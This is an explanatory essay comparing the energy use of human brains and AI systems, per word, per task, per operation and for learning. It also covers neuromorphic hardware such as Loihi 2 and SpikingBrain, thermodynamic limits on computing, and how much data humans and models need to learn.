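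The calculation counts all the energy the brain uses during speech, including energy for seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp defends this by arguing that a brain can't switch these functions off while it talks. That is reasonable for estimating how much energy a person uses to produce a word, but it makes 6 joules a poor estimate of the energy language itself requires.

The machines' figures have the opposite fault, because the benchmark measured only the graphics chips. Judging by Google's measurements of its own service, which Bahi uses to adjust such figures, the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling raise the total by a factor of about 1.7. Bahi's central estimate for a short chat answer, including servers and cooling, is 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. Five estimates for the standard versions of large chat services fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours.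 A short answer has 250 to 500 tokens, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words according to *AgentStop* (2026), a paper on running AI agents on personal devices. A short answer therefore uses about 3 to 8 joules a word, roughly as much as the brain uses.

If the machine's energy use includes cooling, the person's should arguably include the heart and lungs. A whole body uses about 100 watts, which raises the human figure to 30 joules a word, so the models again use less energy per word.

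Zheng and Meister, whose estimate Olin-Ammentorp cites, found that human behaviour conveys about ten bits of information per second, whether a person is talking, solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At 20 watts, the brain uses about 2 joules per bit. But this measure counts only output, and in chess nearly all the work is thinking. When a player thinks for ten minutes and then chooses among 30 legal moves, the player's brain uses 12,000 joules to produce about five bits.

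### Why the result depends on batching

To produce a token, a chip has to bring every parameter the model uses from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. This takes the same energy whether one user is waiting or fifty. Let k be the energy of one such fetch, m the energy of the remaining work for each user, and b the number of users in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp's formula for the energy per token is

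E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b.

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at up to 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading a model that fills the memory takes about 24 milliseconds. If the chip draws 500 watts during that time, generating text for a single user takes 12 joules a token and 24 joules a word, four times the brain's figure. If each read serves 32 users, the energy for reading falls to about 0.8 joules a word for each user. Operators can't keep adding users to a batch, because each step then takes longer and everyone waits longer for the next word.

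A brain serves one person and does no batching. Its synapses store information where signals arrive, so it doesn't have to fetch that information from a separate memory. Some chips modelled on the brain copy this arrangement.

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a network as large as the brain would need about 1,000 graphics chips just to hold its parameters. Those chips could run 1,000 copies of the network at once. Running only one copy at 100 steps a second would take about 300 kilowatts just to move the parameters, as much power as 15,000 brains use.

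Small models can serve one user using little energy. *AgentStop* cites measurements of a model with two billion parameters on an iPhone 14 Pro, which used about 0.1% of the battery to write 60 to 80 words. The battery stores roughly 12 watt-hours, so this is about 0.6 joules a word, a tenth of the brain's figure. However, a model that size is much less capable than the ones in data centres, and its words are less useful. The brain clearly uses less energy only when compared with a large model working for one person, as such a model might have to in a robot or on a private computer.

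### Energy per completed task

Words are also a poor unit because some models write out long hidden reasoning before they answer, so users never see most of the tokens these models process. Bahi's central estimate for an answer from a reasoning model is 4.7 watt-hours, 14 times the figure for a short reply, though nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study. Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, also find that long reasoning and agents raise energy use more than tenfold, partly because they use more tokens and partly because fewer requests can run at the same time, which reduces the savings from batching.

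Agents, which carry out a task through many steps without further instruction, use even more energy. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were earlier material that the agent re-read at each step, and 0.4% were new text from the model. He estimates that this work used about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330.

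Dividing the total by the new text gives nearly 50 joules per token, or about 70 joules a word, more than ten times the brain's 6 joules. But the brain's figure assumes 200 words a minute, and people doing this sort of work don't produce useful words that fast. A programmer who writes 1,000 words of code and notes in an eight-hour day uses 160 watt-hours in the brain alone, or 576 joules a word.

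How long a person could work on the same energy is a more informative comparison. The table uses Bahi's estimates, with their ranges in brackets.

| Work | Energy (watt-hours) | Runs a brain for | Runs a whole body for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to an agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
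| One developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

An agent that uses 150 watt-hours on a task therefore uses less energy than a person's brain if the person would have needed more than seven and a half hours, and less than their whole body if they would have needed more than an hour and a half. Across the range of estimates, the break-even point for the brain ranges from 3 to 14.5 hours. Hausfather's logs don't include how long his tasks would have taken him without the agent, so they don't show whether it used less energy than his brain would have.

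The agent figures are the weakest in the table. They come from the logs of two people, Hausfather and Simon Couch, because no company has published measurements of its own agents. Couch's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) estimates the energy used for each kind of token and applies those estimates to his own records. His median session used 41 watt-hours, while Hausfather's used about 600. Most of that gap probably reflects how they worked, since Couch's typical session made 24 calls to the model and Hausfather's more than a hundred. The figures will also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

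The energy needed to complete a task includes the energy used in failed attempts. If each attempt uses energy E and independently succeeds with probability p, repeating the task until the agent succeeds uses E/p on average. At METR's time horizon, where a model succeeds half the time, completing a task therefore uses twice as much energy on average as a single attempt.

A model that uses less energy per token can still use more energy per completed task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of two open models on 29 automatically checked tasks, with each parameter stored in either 8 bits or 4. The 4-bit versions generally used less energy per token, but on some tasks they needed so many more tokens that a completed task took up to 3.5 times as much energy.

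### Energy per synaptic operation

Comparing the hardware directly avoids the problem of deciding which words or tasks are equivalent. Olin-Ammentorp treats each spike that reaches a synapse as one operation, like a multiplication in an artificial network. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second, the brain performs 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing by its power gives

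7 × 10¹³ ÷ 20 W = 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt

at the low end, and 35 trillion at the high end.

Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey he used fell short of 3.5 trillion. Some reached it by using 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, which take less energy to multiply, and he thought the remaining gap might close within a decade. It may already have closed at the lower end of the brain's range. The Climate Brink reports that Nvidia's B300, at its lowest precision, does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per joule as the H100. The H100's rated maximum is about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, so the B300's is about 11 trillion, which is within the range. These are peak ratings, and a chip does much less while it waits for parameters from memory.

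A synaptic event also involves more than a multiplication. The release of the chemical signal is partly random, its effect depends on what the synapse did a moment before, and the event can change the synapse and so contribute to learning. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for each event. If 100 is right, the brain performs 350 to 3,500 trillion operations per second per watt and is still far more energy-efficient than any chip.

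Even a perfect count would not show which system needs less energy for a task, because the two may need very different numbers of operations to do it, as the pocket calculator shows.

### Energy for learning

The brain does best when the comparison includes learning. Olin-Ammentorp charges a learner for the whole body, since people learn by moving about and trying things. Over 25 years that comes to

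100 W × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours.

By his estimate this would train a model with about ten billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Developers rarely publish how much energy they use to train the leading models. If one training run takes 50 gigawatt-hours, it uses as much energy as the bodies of about 2,300 people use by the age of 25, or as about 11,400 brains use in the same time. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the brain's energy advantage in lifelong learning at orders of magnitude. Fellous and colleagues list inefficiency in energy and data among three gaps that they doubt larger models will close.

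However, a developer can run many copies of a trained model and spread the training energy over all their answers. If the 50-gigawatt-hour model answers a billion messages a day for a year, training adds 0.14 watt-hours to each answer, about 40% more than the 0.34 watt-hours needed to produce it. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years spreads 22 megawatt-hours over 80,000 hours. This adds 275 watt-hours to each hour of work, nearly three times what the body uses in that hour.

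How much of the training energy to count depends on what is being measured. An estimate of the energy used per answer should divide the training energy among all the answers the model gives. To measure how efficiently the model learns, we should count all of the training energy, along with the energy used in earlier failed and experimental runs, because copying a trained model doesn't make the learning more efficient. The brain is well ahead in learning efficiency, although 2,300 to one exaggerates its lead if the model has learned more subjects and languages than any one person could.

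The energy used to train a model can also be divided among many users only while the same parameters suit all of them. If a factory robot had to be retrained for its own building, the energy for that retraining couldn't be divided among users elsewhere. A new employee learns the building with energy her body would have used anyway.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he included 20 years of life and food in that energy, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said the fair comparison was between a trained model and a person answering the same question, and that AI had "probably" caught up on that measure.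 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized his remarks.

His claim about answering questions is plausible for short chats, since a brain uses 0.34 watt-hours in a minute and many questions take a person longer than that. It is much less certain for agents. He was also right that it takes energy to develop an adult's skills, but a 100-watt body uses only 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, a small fraction of any likely figure for training a leading model. Including the energy used over human evolution doesn't help his case, because language models learn from text that evolved people wrote, so that energy would count toward both totals.

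The comparison also does little to address concerns about electricity supply. People grow up and eat whether or not anybody uses ChatGPT, so giving their work to a machine saves almost none of the energy used to raise and feed them. On an average day, Hausfather's agents added about 3 kilowatt-hours to the energy his own body used, more than the 2.4 kilowatt-hours that a 100-watt body uses in 24 hours.

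### The least energy that computing requires

All these comparisons concern present machines, so they can't show whether the brain's efficiency is also a ceiling. Physics does set a minimum for one step in computing, the erasure of information. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, and erasing the bit forces it into one. This halves the number of possible states and so lowers the cell's entropy, roughly a measure of its disorder, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The least heat is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, T = 310 kelvin, it is

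kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

On 20 watts, a brain could therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Takahashi and Hayashi point out that the limit applies to systems that reuse their memory. Brains do this, so the limit applies to them. A device with an endless supply of blank memory could appear to beat the limit, but only because the energy needed to blank the memory was used outside the device.

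Carlsmith's limit method uses this figure to estimate how much computing would match a brain. If each FLOP a machine needs corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough. This is only an upper bound, since the brain may erase far fewer bits, and it would fail if the brain did much of its computing without erasing information.

The brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. Dividing its power by its rate of synaptic events gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per event, which is 10 million to 100 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each event may be equivalent to erasing many bits, so the true gap could be smaller. Yudkowsky estimated it at a factor of about a million.

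Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim instead that the brain could reach 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. Their figure depends on their own model, which puts the brain's storage capacity at 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, thousands of times the existing estimates they quote. Storage capacity is also a doubtful basis for the claim, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not storing it.

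### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Cannell accepts Landauer's formula but argues that no useful computer can work at that minimum. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A switch that used so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, because random heat would flip it. The error rate falls to about 1% at 0.1 eV, and reliable switching takes about 1 eV.

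Cannell then estimates the minimum power the brain needs. Signals lose energy all along an ordinary wire or nerve fibre, and he estimates that the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt. Synapses work with continuously varying quantities carried by many charged particles, and random variation in the number of particles makes the result less precise. To match the precision of an 8-bit multiplication, a synapse needs about 100,000 particles and about 6,000 eV. For all the brain's synapses, this comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit. With the standard figure of 20 watts, the brain would use 10 to 100 times the minimum.

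*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each step:

- A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier to protect it, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics requires it to lose only the 0.02 eV.
- Nothing requires a multiplication to use varying quantities. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, for a minimum of about 0.32 eV.
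- Moving information has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

The second point accounts for much of the disagreement. At 0.32 eV each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second would take 5 to 50 millionths of a watt. The brain uses 20 watts, which is 400,000 to 4 million times as much and close to Yudkowsky's figure.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit when they erase it. He agreed that computers that recover this energy could eventually do better, but doubted that anyone would make them practical soon. When another commenter said that "thermodynamic limits" suggested something much stronger, Cannell conceded that he should say "limits for conventional computation". The remaining dispute is mainly about engineering. The reply is right about physics, but doesn't describe a machine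 that comes near the minimum. Cannell's estimate may be a good guide to ordinary chips, but it would become irrelevant if somebody found a practical way to recover the energy or to send signals without losing it.

If Cannell is right, the brain is near an efficiency ceiling for conventional machines that carry out the same operations in the same way. They might use a tenth of its energy, but not a millionth. He thinks graphics chips are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits, so he expects engineers to have little room for energy savings by the time machines match people, and progress to be slower after that. If the reply is right, physics allows machines hundreds of thousands of times as efficient as the brain, though engineers may not be able to build them.

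Neither position implies a ceiling for a machine that needs fewer operations. For a related reason, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware efficiency determines how far AI can go. His own account started with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

Even if no machine could be more energy-efficient than the brain, a machine could still be more capable, because people can give it more power than a brain gets. Cannell himself calculates that hardware equivalent to a brain could run a thousand times faster if it drew about 10 kilowatts. Electricity is cheap enough to make this worthwhile. Bahi uses the average American household price of 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a machine drawing a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $3.40 an hour to power, less than half the federal minimum wage.

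## What neuromorphic hardware copies from the brain, and what it gains

Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips that copy features of nervous systems. Engineers have concentrated on four features, each of which could save energy:

- Spikes: a unit sends a signal only when its input has built up to a threshold. Units that receive nothing stay idle and use little energy.
- Memory beside the computing: each processing circuit keeps its own parameters, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them for every token.
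- Analogue values: a circuit represents a number by a voltage or current that varies continuously, so a single component can do a multiplication that takes many transistors on a digital chip.
- Learning on the chip: the device adjusts its own parameters while it works, so nobody has to send its data to a data centre and retrain the whole model.

The usual model of a spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total v of its input x. One common version is

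v(t+1) = λv(t) + x(t+1) − θs(t),

where λ is a number below 1 that makes old input fade, θ is the threshold, and s(t) is 1 if the total has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.4, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084. The unit fires on the third step and drops back to about 0.38 on the fourth. A stronger input makes it fire more often.

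Analogue multiplication relies on Ohm's law. A memory cell stores a parameter as its conductance G, and a voltage V across the cell represents the input, so the current through the cell is GV. Currents from cells that share a wire add up, giving the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes. If the rest of the chip is digital, an analogue-to-digital converter must convert that current to a digital value.

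Few chips copy all four features. Intel's Loihi 2 is entirely digital. Each chip has 120 cores with their own memory, and each core can run up to 8,192 artificial neurons. A neuron sends a message only when the message's value is not zero. The value can be a whole number of up to 32 bits, whereas most of the brain's spikes are all-or-nothing. IBM's NorthPole keeps parameters beside its processing circuits but does not use spikes.

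### How much idle units save

Suppose 1,000 input units feed 1,000 output units, with a separate parameter for each of the million connections. An ordinary chip does a million multiplications per token. If only 5% of the input units are active, the other 950 inputs are zero and contribute nothing. A chip that skips them does

50 × 1,000 = 50,000 multiplications,

a twentieth of the work. Ideally, it would also fetch only a twentieth of the parameters.

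Real savings are smaller because different units are active for each token. A message has to identify its sender, and identifying one unit in 1,000 takes 10 bits, so an 8-bit message grows to 18 bits. Memory also delivers data in blocks. Suppose each block holds 32 parameters that belong to 32 different input units. The chip has to fetch the whole block if any of those units is active. If the units are active independently, the probability of this is

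1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

The chip then fetches 81% of the parameters to use 5% of them, and the twentyfold saving in fetching shrinks to about 1.2-fold.

Engineers can avoid this by storing each input unit's parameters side by side, but batching brings the problem back. If a chip serves 32 users at once and each user's token activates a random 5% of the units, the chip has to fetch about 81% of the parameters. Idle units therefore save the most energy in a device that serves one person. Such a device also can't split the energy used for fetching among several users.

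### The argument for judging language models by brain-like chips

Some people argue that neuromorphic hardware is the right comparison for a language model's energy use:

1. The brain is efficient because of spikes, local memory, analogue values and constant learning.
2. Language models do the same kind of work as brains.
3. So chips with these features show how efficient language models could become.

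The brain also saves energy in ways that these chips don't copy. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. Olin-Ammentorp links the neuron's slowness to its low energy use, since an animal only has to react in time to survive, whereas an expensive processor has to be fast to justify its price. Brains are also three-dimensional, while the circuits on a chip are mostly flat. The four features don't matter equally, either. The brain's energy advantage over a language model largely disappears when a data centre batches its requests, which suggests that the advantage comes more from keeping memory where the computation happens than from spikes.

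Language models do some of the same work as brains, but differently. Nearly all of them are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The record of earlier tokens grows with the text, whereas Loihi 2 is better suited to units that each keep a small, fixed amount of information. The research teams that adapted language models to brain-like hardware therefore replaced some or all of the attention with running summaries or with comparisons to a selection of earlier tokens. Such changes can make a model worse at finding details in long texts. The teams' results show how efficient a modified language model can be, but the model may have lost some ability.

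The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. A working chip proves only that its own level of efficiency is possible, and another chip or a better algorithm might use less energy. A disappointing result doesn't establish a limit either, since the engineers may have adapted the model badly.

### A language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues ran a model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Most of its parameters can take only three values, −c, 0 and c, so the chip can add and subtract where it would otherwise multiply. About 35% of these parameters are zero. Skipping them saves calculations but not memory, because storing only the nonzero ones along with their positions would take about 7.5 times as much space as storing them all.

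The table shows the energy each system used when serving one user. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots.

| Model and hardware | Writing, mJ per token | Reading a 500-token prompt, mJ per token | Reading a 16,000-token prompt, mJ per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model on Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The same model on an H100 | 10,100 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| 370M transformer on an H100 | 5,500 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
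| 400M transformer on a Jetson | 723 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| 500M transformer (Qwen) on a Jetson | 791 | 17.9 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 used 4% as much energy as the H100 to generate a token with the same model. But the H100 is a data-centre chip built to run large models for many users, and here it ran a tiny model for one user. With a long prompt, the H100 could process many tokens at once and share each fetch of the parameters among them. On the 16,000-token prompt, it used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

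The Jetson is a fairer comparison because it is built for similar uses. It used nearly twice as much energy as Loihi 2 to generate a token and was about a third as fast. However, the Jetson ran different models, because the software for the Loihi model didn't work on it. The Qwen model was also considerably more accurate, averaging 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 39.8% for the Loihi model in a simulation on a GPU. Guessing would score about 33%. The Jetson's models also used 16 bits for each parameter, and with fewer bits it would have had to fetch less data.

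Abreu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The chips did not yet run the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The researchers had estimated from single-chip tests that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token, but the 24-chip system used 405, almost seven times as much. They expect to bring the figure down, but the difference is a good reason to distrust energy estimates for large neuromorphic systems that nobody has built. Two of the four researchers worked at Intel Labs, so this is not an independent test of Intel's chip.

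Loihi 2 used 405 millijoules per token, or between 0.5 and 0.7 joules per word. The iPhone in the *AgentStop* paper used about the same energy per word while running a model more than five times as large. The phone's figure is rough because it comes from a small change in battery charge, but it suggests that an ordinary low-power chip can compete with a neuromorphic one at this task.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, some of which may have more than a trillion parameters. Even the 3-billion-parameter model IBM ran on NorthPole is hundreds of times smaller than those. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 chips and has room for a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. At one synapse per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need almost eight such systems. The brain has roughly 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses as Hala Point.

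### SpikingBrain and its estimated savings

In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) used much larger models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, but did not run them on neuromorphic chips. They converted the open model Qwen2.5-7B and trained the resulting models on about 150 billion more tokens, using ordinary GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

These models use spikes to encode numbers. The software rounds each unit's output to a whole number, and a suitable chip could send that number one binary digit at a time, with a spike for a 1 and silence for a 0. The number 4 is 100 in binary, so it takes one spike and two silences. On a GPU, the models use the whole numbers directly. They omit the fading total of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because it makes large models harder to train.

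The smaller model would send an average of 1.13 spikes per number. Each spike triggers one 8-bit addition, which takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the energy per number is

1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules.

An ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 0.23 picojoules, and a 16-bit one takes 1.5. From these figures, Pan and colleagues calculate energy savings of 85.2% and 97.7% respectively, but they warn that the estimates are based on idealised hardware.

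The calculation covers arithmetic but not the energy needed to fetch parameters. A chip can leave a unit's parameters in memory only if the unit sends no spikes at all, which was true of just 18.4% of units. Suppose that fetching takes 80% of an 8-bit chip's energy and arithmetic takes the other 20%. The spiking version would then use

0.2 × 0.148 + 0.8 × 0.816 ≈ 0.68

of the original energy, a saving of 32%. The 80% is only an illustration, but a chip that spends most of its energy on fetching can't save anything close to 85% in this way.

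The group tested the idea in more detail in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). They designed a spiking circuit for a new model with 5 billion parameters and simulated it with data from the model. At one clock speed, it drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an ordinary 8-bit circuit, and took up less than a third of the area. The power saving of 46.5% is much smaller than the 85.2% in the earlier calculation, although the model and the circuit were different. Nobody has built the chip, and the ordinary circuit was the team's own design rather than a current GPU. Lower power means less energy only if both circuits do the same work in the same time.

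Both papers report large speed-ups that come from replacing full attention, not from spikes, and the tests ran on Nvidia GPUs. The 2025 paper estimates that SpikingBrain starts answering a four-million-token prompt over 100 times sooner than the model it came from, and the 2026 paper measured a tenfold improvement over a newer model. Replacing full attention also made the 2026 model worse at using information from long texts. It scored 50.9 on a test of this ability, while a comparable Qwen model scored 62.3. Its scores on most other tests were much closer to Qwen's.

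### Memory, learning and conversion

Olin-Ammentorp suggests denser memory, learning in place and fewer conversions between analogue and digital as alternatives to more efficient arithmetic. He estimates the brain's memory at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying its number of synapses by 4.7 bits, a figure based on how much synapses vary in size. The largest AI system in his survey could store 288 gigabytes, so the brain holds roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much.

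A machine may not need hundreds of terabytes of memory to match a person. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is one byte, and models of about that size already do much of what educated people do with language. The shortage of memory affects a robot that has to carry its own computer more than it affects a data centre, which can link many chips together.

The kind of memory matters as well as the amount. The fastest memory on a chip, SRAM, uses six transistors for each bit, and its cells have almost stopped shrinking. An H100 has only 50 megabytes of it in its largest on-chip cache and keeps most data in separate memory chips. Storing a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters beside the computing circuits would take 200 such caches. Olin-Ammentorp suggests using flash, the memory in memory sticks, because manufacturers can stack it in many layers.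 Flash wears out after too many rewrites, but that hardly matters for long-term knowledge that a machine seldom changes. A smaller amount of more durable memory could hold what the machine has learned recently.

Conversion can cancel out the savings from analogue arithmetic. An array with n inputs and n outputs does n² multiplications but has to convert 2n numbers. If each multiplication takes energy a and each conversion takes c, the total per multiplication is

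a + 2c/n,

which has to be less than the energy of a digital multiplication. Large arrays spread the cost of conversion over more multiplications, but digital arithmetic keeps getting cheaper. By the figures in the SpikingBrain paper, moving from 16 bits to 8 cuts the energy of a digital operation by 85%, and the most that an analogue circuit could save falls by the same proportion. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that analogue designs will succeed only if they stay analogue throughout or use signals that are cheaper to convert, such as the timing of a pulse.

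Learning in place would address the brain's largest advantage in energy. In some analogue arrays, engineers can swap the inputs and outputs and measure directly how a change in one affects the other. A digital chip has to store and calculate this information separately during backpropagation. But nobody has found an efficient way for a large language model to select and update only the parameters that a new experience affects. Neither the Loihi 2 test nor the SpikingBrain models included learning on a neuromorphic chip, so they provide no evidence about this advantage. Some companies may not want a commercial chatbot to learn from its users because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, users could then undo its safety training.

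### What ordinary chips have already adopted

Fellous and colleagues trace AI's inefficiency to a mismatch between its design and the brain's, and propose sparse, event-driven computing. But ordinary systems have already adopted milder versions of several brain-like features. GPUs now handle 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, roughly the precision estimated for a synapse, and some can skip zeros. Other digital chips keep parameters in local memory and move only the data that passes between units.

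Many leading language models also leave most of their parameters idle. In a design called a mixture of experts, a small network selects which groups of parameters to use for each token. The larger SpikingBrain model, for example, uses 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters per token. The parameters in each group can be adjacent in memory, so the chip can fetch them in whole blocks and avoid the irregular memory access that wastes energy when single units switch on and off.

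Software gives ordinary chips another advantage. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code, replace some functions with approximations and add special neurons for sums that a GPU program can do in one line. Even switching to a different brand of GPU can be difficult. On MetaX's chips, the SpikingBrain team had to use older versions of standard software, which made some calculations slower. A new chip therefore has to save enough energy to justify rewriting the software, while competing chips keep improving.

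Olin-Ammentorp accepts that GPUs and neural networks succeeded partly because they happened to suit each other, which the researcher Sara Hooker calls winning the "hardware lottery". If so, the dominance of GPUs is weak evidence that their design is the best one for AI, but it is still a good reason for a data centre to buy them, especially since batching already reduces the overhead of fetching parameters, the main overhead that neuromorphic chips could cut.

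### Sensors and robots

The case for brain-like hardware is stronger in devices that run on little power and respond to one stream of events. In an event camera, which imitates part of what the retina does, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera records every pixel in every picture, even if nothing has moved.

An ordinary camera with a million pixels that records 100 pictures a second at 8 bits per pixel produces 800 million bits a second. If 1% of the pixels change between pictures and an event camera uses 32 bits to report the place and time of each change, it sends 32 million bits a second, a 25th as much. But if more than a quarter of the pixels change, as they might when a robot turns its head, the event camera sends more data than the ordinary one. It also misses whatever stays the same, so Fellous and colleagues want to combine its signals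 with ordinary pictures, as a step towards copying more of what the retina does.

A chip like Loihi 2 can process these signals as they arrive and do little in between. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work by Intel researchers in which Loihi 2 processed signals such as audio and video far faster and more efficiently than the alternatives. Independent tests and harder tasks would make this more convincing. Olin-Ammentorp complains that engineers still demonstrate new hardware on a 30-year-old collection of handwritten digits.

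Robots also need quick responses, and they can't wait for other users' requests to fill a batch. In the Loihi 2 test, the model began to answer a 500-token prompt in 99 milliseconds, while a transformer of similar size on the Jetson took 659. The 24 chips drew about 17 watts while the model generated text, slightly less than a human brain uses. That is reasonable for a robot with a large battery, but the model scored barely better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests. A more capable model would need more chips and more power, or the denser memory that Olin-Ammentorp wants engineers to develop.

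## How much data people and models need to learn

The brain's clearest lead over machines is in data efficiency, or how little data it needs to learn a skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, put numbers on that lead in his 2026 essay. He supposes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He estimates that a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

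Research on children suggests that Patel's human figure is, if anything, too high. A post on the forum LessWrong arguing against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues, in which children under four heard a few million words a year from adults. Patel's rate implies almost 12 million a year. Older children also read, and BabyLM, a research competition described below, uses an estimate of about 100 million words by the age of 13. Patel's total could therefore be two to four times too high.

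Patel's range for models is harder to check, because the leading companies don't publish their totals. The LessWrong post lists public totals of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 74,000 to 200,000 times his human figure. A millionfold gap would require training on 200 trillion tokens.

Counting errors can't explain a gap of about 100,000 to one between the number of words a model trains on and the number a person learns from. The dispute is about whether the two totals are comparable, since people inherit something from evolution, take in much more than words and never learn most of what a model learns.

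### What evolution supplied

The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* points out that a toddler learning to speak and a squirrel learning to find its way around both start with circuits that evolution shaped over some 500 million years. If this evolution counts as training, the child's 200 million tokens are only the last stage.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can store at most 0.75 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. In *Critique of Pure Learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates that listing every connection in a human brain would take about a million times as much information as the genome contains. A complete list would fit in the genome of a worm with 7,000 synapses.

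Zador nevertheless thinks inheritance explains most of the gap. He argues that animals learn no better than machines, and that their genomes store rules for wiring a brain, not a list of its connections. Mice of two related species, for example, build their own species' kind of burrow even when the other species raises them. He and Alex Koulakov also showed that a small network can generate a large one. In one test, a network with about 10,000 parameters produced one with 3.3 million that could play the video game Beam Rider.

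This weakens Patel's reply, because the size of the genome limits how much information evolution can pass on but not the size of the useful network that information can describe. The idea that evolution did the equivalent of a language model's training still has a problem, because English vocabulary and the rules of the road are too recent to be in any genome. Evolution could have supplied a brain that learns such things quickly, and Patel suggests that it found good settings and goals for learning. Curiosity may be one of these goals. The LessWrong post cites Agent57, a program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, including some where points are so rare that earlier programs learned almost nothing.

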